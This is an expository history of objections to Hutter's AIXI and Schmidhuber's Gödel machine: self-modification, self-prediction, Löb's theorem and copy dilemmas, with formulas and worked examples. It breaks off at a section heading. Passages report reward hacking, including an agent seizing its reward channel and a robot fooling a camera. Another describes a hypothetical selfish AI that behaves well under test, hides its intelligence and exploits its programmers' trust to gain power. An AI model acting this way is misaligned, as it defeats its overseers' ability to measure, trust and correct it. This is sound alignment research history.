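# Self-modification and self-trust objections to AIXI before the 2013 tiling-agents paper

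## What AIXI is, and what it leaves out about its own program

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from experience which actions bring it reward. Marcus Hutter set it out in an April 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. No computer can run AIXI, because the definition calls for a sum over all computer programs. From about 2002, critics also objected that although AIXI picks actions that affect the world, it seemed to have no way to reason about actions that affect AIXI itself, such as rewriting the program that will choose its later actions, or about whether to trust a successor. Critics developed this objection on mailing lists, in rival designs and in formal papers. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also wrote a 2013 paper with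 Marcello Herreshoff on tiling agents, which are agents whose decision rule approves building successors with the same rule and goals.

That complaint covers several distinct objections to different parts of the theory. Separating them requires a fairly exact account of how AIXI chooses an action.

### The loop between agent and environment

Hutter starts from the usual framework of reinforcement learning. In each cycle the agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back a percept consisting of an observation and a number called the reward. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses whether two spinning 50-cent coins will settle with zero, one or two heads showing. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the sight of the settled coins is the observation and the money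 won is the reward. Guessing one every time is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are badly biased, zero or two may be better, and a learning agent should notice and switch.

The framework fixes the roles of agent and environment but leaves open how either works internally. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models both as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private tape for its calculations. Hutter makes these work tapes "mutually inaccessible", so the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's calculations.

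Philosophers and AI researchers call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic", meaning that they stand outside their environment and exchange only a fixed set of signals with it. A physical machine lacks this protection because its program sits in memory chips that belong to the same world as everything else it can reach. It can improve or damage itself because it is made of parts.

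### The action equation

The simplest version of AIXI fits on one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1..a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1..o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. The symbol $k$ is the current cycle, and $m$ is the last cycle of a finite lifetime that the designer sets in advance.

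The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1..a_m)$ is the string of percepts $U$ outputs when it runs $q$ on those actions. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the percepts in question, including all those the agent has already received. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, so the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, and a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.

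This weighted collection is the Solomonoff mixture, named after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it in the 1960s to predict sequences of symbols. Hutter extended it by letting the programs take the agent's actions as input. Learning then needs no separate mechanism, because each new percept eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the remaining programs keep their weights. Random environments don't need one either, because they can be treated as mixtures of deterministic ones.

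The bracket $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. Each sum in front of it averages over the percepts that the environment might return, and each maximum picks the action with the highest average. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose the next action, much as a chess program considers move and reply in turn. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action instead of its value, and AIXI outputs that action.

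Hutter also gives a recursive form, in which the structure that matters for self-modification is easier to see. Write $h$ for the history so far, $x$ for the next percept and $\xi$ for the probability that the mixture assigns to it. The value of a history is then

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{x} \, [\, r(x) + V(hax) \,] \cdot \xi(x \mid ha)$$

The value of acting now includes the value of the next history, $V(hax)$, which begins with another maximum over actions. Hutter defines $V(hax)$ as the reward expected in later cycles when the policy that maximises expected reward chooses the outputs. So when AIXI evaluates an action, the calculation uses the same maximising rule to choose every later action. This is correct for an agent that nothing can alter. But the formula has no variable for the program that will choose the next action, so it cannot represent the current action changing that program.

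### A rewrite that looks better than it is

A two-step example shows what can go wrong. At step one, the agent can rewrite its own program or leave it alone. Rewriting gives a reward of 0.2 and installs a program that outputs 0 from then on, while leaving the program alone gives no reward. At step two, outputting 1 gives a reward of 1 and outputting 0 gives none.

| Choice at step one | Reward at step one | Step two in AIXI's equation | AIXI's value | Step two in fact | Real value |
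|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AIXI rewrites, because 1.2 exceeds 1, and ends with 0.2.

The calculation wrongly assumes that AIXI will still choose the output at step two. The maximum at that step selects output 1, but the machine is by then running the installed program, which can only output 0. The environment program correctly predicts the percept that would follow each output, and it gives a reward of 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0 both before and after the rewrite.

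Everitt, Filan and colleagues later gave both numbers a formal meaning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an action has two parts, something done to the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. They define two probability measures over histories. Under the "ignorant" measure, the first policy goes on choosing every action, whatever policies its actions name. Under the "realistic" measure, each action comes from the policy named one step earlier. The value of 1.2 is an expectation under the ignorant measure, and 0.2 is an expectation under the realistic one. They prove that an agent which maximises ignorant value is indifferent between rewriting itself and not, provided that neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on the rewrites themselves. Such an agent will rewrite itself for any gain, however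 small, and in the example the rewrite comes with 0.2. They add that agents built on a dualistic picture are typically ignorant in this sense.

One reply in AIXI's defence is that its mixture contains every computable environment, including ones that stop responding to the agent's outputs once it has rewritten itself. Let $q$ be the program behind the table, and let $q'$ be a program that matches $q$ except that after a rewrite it gives no reward at step two, whatever the agent outputs. Under $q'$ the rewrite is worth 0.2, which is its true value. AIXI can therefore represent the loss, but as a fact about how the environment responds rather than a fact about itself.

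Whether this helps depends on the weights. Suppose that only these two programs are left and that $q'$ has a share $w$ of the total weight. The rewrite is then worth $0.2 + (1 - w)$, or $1.2 - w$, against 1 for leaving the program alone, so AIXI declines only if $w$ is above 0.2. If $q'$ is one bit longer than $q$, its share is one third, the rewrite is worth about 0.87, and AIXI declines. If $q'$ is three bits longer, its share is one ninth, the rewrite is worth about 1.09, and AIXI goes ahead. Real environment programs would be far longer, and their relative lengths depend on the choice of $U$ and on everything the agent has seen. An agent that had watched other machines stop working after a botched reprogramming might well have short programs in its mixture that predict the same for itself. The equation therefore allows AIXI to refuse the rewrite but does not guarantee that it will.

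AIXI also cannot learn whether $q$ or $q'$ is correct by trying an irreversible rewrite. The two predict the same percepts before the rewrite. They still agree afterwards, because the installed program outputs 0, for which $q$ gives no reward, and $q'$ gives no reward for any output. AIXI is also no longer running by then, so it could not draw a conclusion. If a loose cable instead blocked the agent's outputs for ten cycles, AIXI would keep computing, output 1, receive no reward and discard $q$.

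Hutter noticed a similar problem in 2003, when he considered a robot with a battery. The robot may work perfectly until the battery is almost flat and then stop for good, which leaves too little time to learn how to maintain itself. His answer was that an embodied robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in capacity to survive, just as animals have reflexes and are protected when young. Experience cannot replace this built-in capacity, because he assumed a lifetime of around $2^{32}$ cycles and about $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept, far too many for an agent to try each one. Hutter's main learning result also offers no assurance about an action that the agent has never taken. The result shows that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, but it takes the agent's actual actions as given.

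AIXI's equation also assigns no extra value to a rewrite that would make the agent better at choosing actions, because it already assumes ideal choices in every later cycle. In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, asked whether it would improve itself, and answered "likely yes", since this helps to increase reward. For AIXI itself, that answer is hard to reconcile with the nested maxima, because better sensors or stronger motors could raise the value of a plan but a better decision rule could not. The answer fits a physical approximation of AIXI more easily, since such a machine has bad choices to correct. Hutter described many questions of this kind as essentially unexplored.

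### AIXItl, the version with limits

AIXI is incomputable, so Hutter also defined a version, which he later called AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he claimed that this version is superior to any other agent limited to time $t$ and space $l$, and that its computation time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$.

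Like most AI research, the idea assumes that some program of moderate length and speed would behave intelligently enough. If such a program exists with at most $l$ bits and at most $t$ steps per cycle, then a machine that runs all programs within those limits will run it too. There are about $2^l$ of these programs and each gets $t$ steps, so a cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even at a length of 100 bits, this means running some $10^{30}$ programs in every cycle. Hutter compared the scheme to monkeys typing at random until one produces Shakespeare, and remarked that the difficult part is picking out the right monkey.

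Hutter's solution makes each candidate program $p$ output a rating $w$ along with its action. The rating is the program's estimate of the future reward it would collect if it stayed in control. AIXItl takes the action proposed by whichever program gives itself the highest rating. Without a further restriction, a program could gain control by overrating itself, so Hutter admits only programs that provably never do so. He calls $p$ a valid approximation, written VA($p$), if in every cycle and after every possible history its rating is at most its true expected reward under the Solomonoff mixture. A candidate takes part only if VA($p$) has a formal proof of length at most $l_P$ in a chosen system of axioms and rules. This restriction sacrifices little in the long run, because there are provably valid programs whose ratings get arbitrarily close to the highest achievable value, given enough time.

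AIXItl finishes its proof search before its first action. It generates every string of length $l_P$, keeps each program $p$ for which some string is a proof of VA($p$), and discards programs longer than $l$ bits. In each cycle after that, it runs the remaining programs on the history, rates any that exceeds $t$ steps at zero, outputs the action of the highest-rated program and waits for the next percept. The setup takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. Hutter concedes that this would normally far exceed the total running time of all the cycles, since proofs about a program tend to be much longer than the program.

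He lists other weaknesses too. AIXItl will never use a valid approximation if no proof of its validity exists, or if every such proof is longer than $l_P$. A program may produce excellent actions but be unable to justify them with a high rating. A candidate may also have to continue a strategy that another candidate began.

The loop matters for self-modification because no step returns to the proofs once the cycles have begun. The axioms, rules of inference, proof checker and rule for comparing ratings stay as the designer wrote them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes AIXItl's theorem provers as hardwired and unmodifiable, and presents this as a reason to prefer his own design. AIXItl may take advice from different candidate programs in different cycles, but the program that selects among them does not change.

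The proof check also gives no protection in the two-step example. One candidate program advises rewriting at step one and output 1 at step two. Hutter defines its true expected reward as the reward it would receive if its outputs reached the environment in every cycle. In the table's environment that reward is 1.2, so a rating of 1.2 is not an overstatement under his definition. The proof check rules out programs that overstate their value as defined, but it cannot correct the definition's assumption that the program always remains in control.

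### Three objections

The first objection, which the example illustrates, is that AIXI plans as if the same maximiser will choose all its future actions. It applies directly to AIXI, and also to AIXItl, which inherits AIXI's definition of value. A critic who raises it has to answer the reply about unresponsive environments. The dispute then depends on how much weight such environments have and whether the agent can find out about them in time.

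A second objection, about what AIXI can believe rather than how it plans, is that its hypotheses leave out its own program. AIXI is usually defined to consider all environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning some program can approximate them ever more closely from below. AIXI's own behaviour does not meet this condition. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, and an AIXI that met its twin would have no exactly correct hypothesis about it. The same is true of an environment that contains the agent's own workings.

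It is not clear how much this matters. AIXI with a camera could observe the body that houses it, and its mixture contains computable programs that imitate AIXI's behaviour to some degree. In 2012 Hutter suggested that self-awareness in a technical sense might need only a model of the world that includes the agent and "aspects of its own algorithm", and he left open whether AIXI has such a model. AIXItl has a different limitation. It is computable, so the Solomonoff mixture does include environments that contain a copy of it. But AIXItl needs about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, and a candidate program gets only $t$, so no candidate can simulate the whole of AIXItl before it has to answer.

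These two objections are separate. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification may still rank its actions by the ignorant value. Giving an agent a model of its own program therefore does not ensure that it plans correctly, and the hypotheses and the planning rule must be repaired separately.

The third objection is that a reasoner relying on proofs cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same proof system. To approve the successor, the first agent would have to accept that whatever the successor proves is true, and the successor proves exactly what the first agent can prove. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: a sufficiently strong formal system can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. The objection applies to agents that act on proofs about their successors.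 The best-known such design is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which weighs hypotheses and averages over them, and Hutter stresses that deductive logic has no place in its architecture. An agent that solved the problem posed by Löb's theorem could still accept the 0.2.

AIXItl falls between the two camps. It depends on proofs, but it has no step for deciding whether to replace its proof checker, so it never has to approve a successor. The designer picks the axioms and is the one who has to trust them. The difficulty still arises for one kind of candidate program that Hutter considers. In each cycle, such a program tries to prove that its own rating is not an overstatement, and it outputs a rating of zero if it cannot. Hutter writes that proving such a program valid is no problem, since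 one need only inspect it and see that it does the checking itself. This is correct if the rating is evident from the way the program computes it, or if the program uses a weaker proof system than AIXItl does. If both use the same system, the outer proof has to get from "the program found a proof of this" to "this is true". Löb's theorem blocks that step in general, unless one verifies every proof short enough for the program to find. This connection is an inference from Hutter's definitions, and he does not draw it when he discusses valid approximations. The practical effect on AIXItl is slight, because it would leave out such a candidate, as it does any other program whose validity it cannot prove.

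## The first arguments on mailing lists, 2002 to 2003

On 24 April 2002, Hutter put AIXI up for discussion on the Everything list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. He wrote that he had developed a decision maker that acts optimally in any environment, assuming only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution.

### Wei Dai on where an agent's goals belong

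Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002). In Hutter's model the reward comes from the environment, so the environment must contain a procedure that judges the agent's actions and scores them with a number. Dai asked how that procedure could be intelligent enough. Unless it is as intelligent as the agent, he argued, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving anything. He added that assuming a clever enough environment only shifts the problem to the environment. Dai's example of exploiting such weaknesses was drug abuse. Similarly, a robot rewarded for each assembled part that a camera counts could hold up a photograph of finished parts.

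Dai called the agent the subject and proposed making the evaluation part of it. This would first require a formal way to state the subject's real objectives. These would have to cover the environment's internal state as well as the information the subject receives, since people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. Someone would then have to invent a decision algorithm that works for any set of objectives and show that it is close to optimal. Dai expected this to be very difficult because there was very little theory about the internal states of algorithms in general.

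The post responds directly to Hutter's work, but it concerns the source of AIXI's goals and raises none of the three objections about self-modification and self-trust. It has a consequence for self-modification that Dai did not discuss. An evaluator inside the agent is part of the program that the agent might rewrite, so an agent able to fool a weak evaluator outside itself might also be able to edit one inside.

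Dai later recalled that Hutter never responded to the post. Elsewhere Hutter accepted that AIXI might hack into its own reward feedback, but he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. The comparison is not very reassuring, since AIXI values survival only as a way of getting more reward, and an agent that had seized its reward channel and could defend it would have no reason to stop.

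### A challenge that AIXItl was supposed to fail

The argument about copies came in 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People there often discussed how much computation AIXI would need. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of messages on Hutter's website, one contributor finds the work more exciting in theory than in practice. Another thinks the exponent in the running time could be small enough for human-level AI on silicon.

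Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, announced a challenge that he said AIXItl would fail. His claim did not depend on how much computation AIXItl required. He said the challenge would be intuitively fair and physically realisable, and would have important counterparts in the real world. Rational reasoning could solve it, but only reasoning of a kind that AIXItl could not carry out. Reward alone would measure success, so a defender could not blame a failure on a disagreement about what the agent ought to value.

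Shane Legg, who later wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Hutter, guessed that the challenge involved Gödel statements, which a formal system cannot prove but which are true if the system is consistent. Legg imagined giving AIXI a series of mathematical hypotheses, some of them Gödelian, and rewarding it for each correct verdict. He doubted his guess because it sounded too much like Roger Penrose, the physicist who had argued that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no machine can.

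Yudkowsky rejected the guess and defended AIXItl. He pointed out that Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system such as *Principia Mathematica* is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true but unprovable in it. The system can prove this conditional too. To assert the statement outright, one has to believe that the system is consistent, and people believe this by induction, because nobody has yet found a contradiction. AIXItl can also reason by induction. On the first few theorems it would probably infer rules like those of the *Principia*. Once it lost reward for misjudging a Gödel statement, it would switch to more complex rules that gave the right answer for such statements, and in the limit it would infer whatever procedure the examiner was using.

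Yudkowsky even expected AIXItl to beat humans with the same limits on time and program length. A person who had learned to recognise the self-referential construction behind Gödel statements might habitually call them all true, including the one built from that person's own reasoning, which would make that one false. So in 2003 he did not regard incompleteness as AIXItl's weakness. His worry about agents that must trust their own proofs came in later work and concerned a different kind of agent.

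Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, was harder to persuade. Yudkowsky had claimed that some physically realisable problems are easy for humans to solve for maximum reward but impossible for AIXI to solve, even in principle. Goertzel answered that he did not see this and did not believe it, though he admitted that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that his challenge was one example, which he had found by noticing that AIXI's decision process cannot handle what he called "Golden correlations". He had explained this idea to only two other people, so Goertzel could assess the example but not the theory behind it.

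Later readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, described the challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma argument. They said that AIXI is vulnerable in such games because it lacks reflectivity, the ability to reason about itself, and that it would defect even against a mirror image of itself. The reconstruction below follows their description and uses illustrative payoffs.

### AIXItl against its own copy

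Suppose two identical machines run AIXItl with identical histories. They play a single game in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. The table gives one machine's reward.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| AIXItl cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| AIXItl defects | 5 | 1 |

AIXItl's candidate programs cannot predict the copy by running it, because that would take about $2^l$ times as long as each program is allowed, or about a million times as long when $l$ is 20. Faster hardware does not help, because raising $t$ increases the time needed to run the copy in the same proportion. A sufficiently large AIXItl could simulate a smaller one, but not one of equal size.

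A human in the same position could not simulate a duplicate within the time limit either, but can reason that two identical minds with identical inputs will reach the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each player, and mutual defection, worth 1 to each, so the human cooperates.

Recognising a copy can also take little computation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) cites simple programs from the 1980s, by McAfee and by Howard, that cooperate with exact copies of themselves. Such a program compares the opponent's source code with its own, which takes far less time than running the opponent's code.

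The cost of simulation is therefore only part of the difficulty. Imagine that a candidate somehow learned what the copy was about to do. If the copy was going to cooperate, defecting would pay 5 instead of 3, and if it was going to defect, defecting would pay 1 instead of 0. A perfectly informed candidate would advise defection either way. The copy would be receiving the same advice, so both machines would defect and get 1. More generally, if AIXItl's hypotheses fix the copy's move independently of its own and give a probability $c$ that the copy cooperates, then

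$$\text{value of cooperating} = 3c, \qquad \text{value of defecting} = 5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c$$

Defecting is better by $1 + c$, whatever $c$ is.

In a reply to Dai, Yudkowsky instead treated the decision as the output of a mathematical pattern that both physical machines carry out, so both players make whichever move the pattern outputs. With enough rationality and a high enough known correlation between the two processes, the pattern will output "cooperate". Let $u(a, m)$ be the reward when one player makes move $a$ and the other makes move $m$. AIXItl averages $u(a, m)$ over its predictions of $m$, while Yudkowsky's rule compares $u(a, a)$ for the two moves, which is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

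Whether this shows a fault in AIXItl depends on one's theory of rational choice. Many decision theorists would defend defection even against a perfect copy, because neither player's move causes the other's. But Yudkowsky had judged agents by their reward, and the cooperating pair gets more reward. One reader on LessWrong objected that it was arbitrary to grade minds on a few hand-picked games, because a feature that helps in one game may be useless or harmful in another. This objection has some force against decision theory in general, but less here, because software is easy to copy and an AI that ran on many machines might often meet its own copies.

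A better defence of AIXItl resembles the reply about unresponsive environments in the two-step example. The Solomonoff mixture contains very simple programs that pay 3 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. Such a program predicts the true outcome perfectly, without any description of AIXItl. Suppose that these mirror programs have a share $w$ of the total weight, and that the remaining programs treat the copy's move as independent, with probability $c$ of cooperation. Then

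$$\text{value of cooperating} = 3w + 3c(1-w), \qquad \text{value of defecting} = w + (1+4c)(1-w)$$

Cooperation has the higher value when

$$w > \frac{1+c}{3+c}$$

The threshold is one third if the other programs predict that the copy will defect, about 0.43 if they give it an even chance, and one half if they predict that it will cooperate. AIXI's calculation can therefore favour cooperation even if the agent doesn't know that it is playing against a copy. AIXItl has a further condition because it follows the candidate that can provably justify the highest rating for itself. One candidate might reproduce the human's reasoning and advise cooperation, but AIXItl would take that advice only if no admissible candidate advising defection gave itself a higher rating.

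In a single game, AIXItl has no earlier rounds to learn the correct hypothesis from, and repeating the game may not help. If both machines defect in the first round, each sees the other defect. Both the mirror program and a program in which the opponent always defects predict this, so their relative weights stay the same as long as both machines keep defecting. A single round of mutual cooperation would eliminate the program that always defects, but AIXItl would first have to choose to cooperate. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a later essay on LessWrong, makes the general point that two models with identical predictive power can lead AIXI to very different actions.

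AIXItl might still learn about itself in other ways. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about related problems, had discussed them with Hutter and summarised his view that an agent with a camera can watch its own body act and form a model of its hardware, much as people see their own hand holding the pen when they write. The commenter allowed that the model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's actions. Such an agent might well recognise a robot with the same body, but to expect the same move from it, the agent would also have to connect the other robot's hidden calculation with its own.

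### What Hutter had claimed

Hutter's supporters could also reply that he never promised good results in a world containing the agent's own program. This is correct for AIXI, because he assumed a computable environment, and a world containing a second AIXI is not computable.

AIXItl is computable, so a world containing a copy of it satisfies Hutter's assumption, and the defence has to rest on how he compares agents. Hutter claims that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, a comparison that puts different agents into the same environment. In Yudkowsky's challenge, as reconstructed here, the environment changes with the contestant, because the human plays a human copy and AIXItl plays a copy of AIXItl. If both played the same opponent, and that opponent always cooperated, AIXItl could defect and get 5 while a cooperating human got 3. The human has an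 advantage only when each contestant's program also determines how the opponent behaves.

So the challenge does not refute Hutter's theorem, but the reply defends the theorem by interpreting it more narrowly. Someone who reads that AIXItl is superior to every agent within its limits may reasonably expect it to do at least as well as those agents when each plays against its own copy, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

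Later work also weakened the guarantees that the reply relies on. One was Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy, even one that always outputs zero, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The paper also shows that some choices of universal Turing machine can bring AIXI's score on a standard measure of intelligence arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI therefore has weaker guarantees than its early descriptions suggested, even in worlds without copies.

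The arithmetic in the argument about copies also applies to self-modification, although this link is an inference. If AIXItl considered building another AIXItl with the same limits, its candidates could not simulate that successor either. They might predict its behaviour by some shortcut, but the design does not include one.

### What Yudkowsky wanted from an AI that rewrites itself

By this time Yudkowsky had been writing for several years about what he called Friendly AI, an AI that remains beneficial to humans as it becomes more intelligent. He was mainly concerned with systems capable of rapid recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. His 2001 book-length essay *Creating Friendly AI* discussed how such a system should handle changes to its highest-level goals.

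Bill Hibbard, a researcher who favoured reinforcement learning and government regulation of AI, complained that this work's guidelines used crucial terms, such as "valid" and "mistaken" goals, without giving rigorous standards for them. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) conceded that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete. A working theory, he wrote, would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations that the AI knows how to perform. He called the missing piece "a naturalistic description of moral systems building moral systems".

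This is a demanding standard for self-modification. He did not want programmers to give an AI a morality frozen in time, because he expected people of the future to find today's morality barbaric, much as people now see the morality of the early twentieth century. The AI would have to understand moral failure and moral improvement as well as humans do. It would therefore need some way to tell whether a change to its goals corrected a mistake or introduced one. He added that a young AI of this kind should not act in the real world at all.

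In his exchange with Goertzel he had explained why he thought programmers could not simply learn these things by experiment. In his example, a programmer builds an entirely selfish AI and expects it to improve itself no faster than linearly. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperation serves its interests, so it behaves well and every test appears to confirm the programmer's theory. Once it has become much more intelligent than the programmer expects, it can hide this, invent a reassuring explanation of its behaviour and use the programmer's trust to gain power. The programmer discovers the mistake only when it is too late to correct.

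AIXI meets little of the standard that Yudkowsky set out for Hibbard. It receives sensory information, and its hypotheses describe an external world, but its goal is the sum of its rewards and refers to nothing else in that world. Dai had pointed out a similar gap a year earlier, though Yudkowsky's message to Hibbard does not mention him. AIXI's hypotheses also take its actions as input without describing the calculation that produces them, so they cannot represent one moral system building another. AIXI also cannot conclude that its reward is mistaken, so if its designers reward the wrong thing, a better AIXI will pursue it more effectively.

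Hutter had not offered AIXI as a theory of morality, so these gaps do not count against his mathematics. Yudkowsky valued AIXI as a test case because its definition was complete. When he criticised an ordinary AI project, its designers could always answer that some future feature would fix the problem, but nobody could give that answer for AIXI because its equation was fixed.

Yudkowsky's requirement in 2003 was broader than the one that defines a tiling agent. A tiling agent approves successors that share its goals, whereas the AI he described to Hibbard would sometimes need to approve a successor with better goals. He told Hibbard that he had not yet fully specified how this would work, and agreed that the lack of a full specification was alarming.

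## The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself when it has a proof, 2003 to 2012

The Gödel machine came from the same research circle as AIXI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published the design in September 2003, and one of his grants had funded some of Hutter's early work. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) complained that traditional learning algorithms are hardwired, so people have to invent each better algorithm and prove that it works. He wanted a program that would do this itself and apply the result to any part of its own code. He thanked Hutter, Legg and Goertzel for their comments but cited none of the mailing-list arguments about AIXI.

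### A solver and a proof searcher

A Gödel machine is software for an ordinary computer. Elsewhere, on the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber explains that any conventional computer can become one by loading the right program, and that the result is no more powerful than a Turing machine. It works in discrete steps. At each step a string of bits, $s$, records the machine's whole state, including its inputs, outputs, clock and program $p$. The rest of the world has a state too, $Env$. A typical goal is to maximise

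$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau = \text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $E_\mu$ is the expectation under the probability distribution $\mu$ that governs the environment. The machine may not know $\mu$ exactly. Prolonging the machine's life counts in an action's favour because it adds terms to the sum. A designer could choose a different utility function, such as one that rewards good performance in the worst case.

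The initial program has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one, chooses the machine's outputs to the environment. A proof searcher looks for a change to the program and a proof that the change would be useful. Schmidhuber calls the small program that would make the change *switchprog*. It can overwrite anything, including the solver, the searcher and the axioms, except the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

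### The axioms

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer stores in the initial program. Hardware axioms specify how each instruction changes the machine's state. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, a number that records which instruction comes next, goes up by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump. Reward axioms fix the cost of each instruction and output, and the value of each input. In another example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11. Utility axioms state the overall goal, such as the sum above. The goal accounts for computing time, so the machine takes into account the time spent searching for improvements when it decides whether to continue the search.

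Environment axioms restrict how the outside world may respond. They can be so weak that they allow every computable probability distribution, or so strong that they predict every input. Between these extremes, Schmidhuber's options include his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The designer also supplies the standard axioms of arithmetic, string manipulation and probability theory.

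The last group, the initial-state axioms, gives the contents of memory at step one, including the initial program. The program therefore contains a complete description of itself. To show that this need not be circular, Schmidhuber points out that some programs can print their own text. Such a program stores part of its text as data and uses the data twice, once to print the instructions and once to print the data.

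Because of this self-description, the second objection to AIXI, that AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own program, does not apply to a Gödel machine. A Gödel machine can prove theorems about what its solver will output tomorrow, or how long its proof searcher will take, in the same way as it proves theorems about anything else.

### From axioms to a rewrite

Only six instructions can change a proof or act on it. Among them, *get-axiom* adds an axiom as the proof's next line, and *apply-rule* applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines and adds the result. For instance, modus ponens derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". *Delete-theorem* frees storage, *set-switchprog* specifies the code for the proposed change, and *check* tests whether the latest line is the kind of theorem that justifies a rewrite. Verifying the proof is trivial because no instruction can insert an incorrect line.

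The sixth instruction, *state2theorem*, lets the machine record the contents of its own memory as a theorem. If the machine calls it at step 7,770,000, the new theorem might state that bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at step 7,775,555, since the preliminary checks and reading the clock took 5,555 steps. The instruction produces no theorems about parts of memory that reading would change, such as the reading routine's own pointers. It is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

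Schmidhuber's searcher runs through proof techniques, his term for programs that output proofs, whereas AIXItl generates every possible string. A short program can print a very long proof if the proof is regular enough. Each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, for example $K^{-\ell(w)}$, where $K$ is the number of instructions in the language and $\ell(w)$ is the length of the technique. In phase $i$, the searcher takes each technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, runs it for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, and then undoes its effects.

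Suppose the language has eight instructions and a technique of five instructions needs 1,024 steps to print the right proof. Its probability is $8^{-5}$, or $2^{-15}$. The technique first runs in phase 15, for one step, and gets its 1,024 steps in phase 25. The phases through 25 take at most about $2^{26}$ steps in total, or 67 million, not counting bookkeeping. The search therefore takes up to about 65,000 times as many steps as the technique alone. This factor doesn't depend on how long the technique has to run, which is why Schmidhuber can call the search optimal up to a constant. However, the factor grows eightfold with each instruction added to the technique.

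The search ends when *check* finds a target theorem, which has the form

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory that starts at 0, and the symbol $\oplus$ means that the bit takes the value shown while the rest of the state stays unchanged. The left side is the utility of running switchprog at time $t_1$. The right side is the utility of leaving the program alone, in which case the proof searcher carries on. Time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The machine can run switchprog only through *check*. If enough time is left, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to switchprog.

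Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces "$>$" with "$\geq$", so the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change does no harm.

### The global optimality theorem

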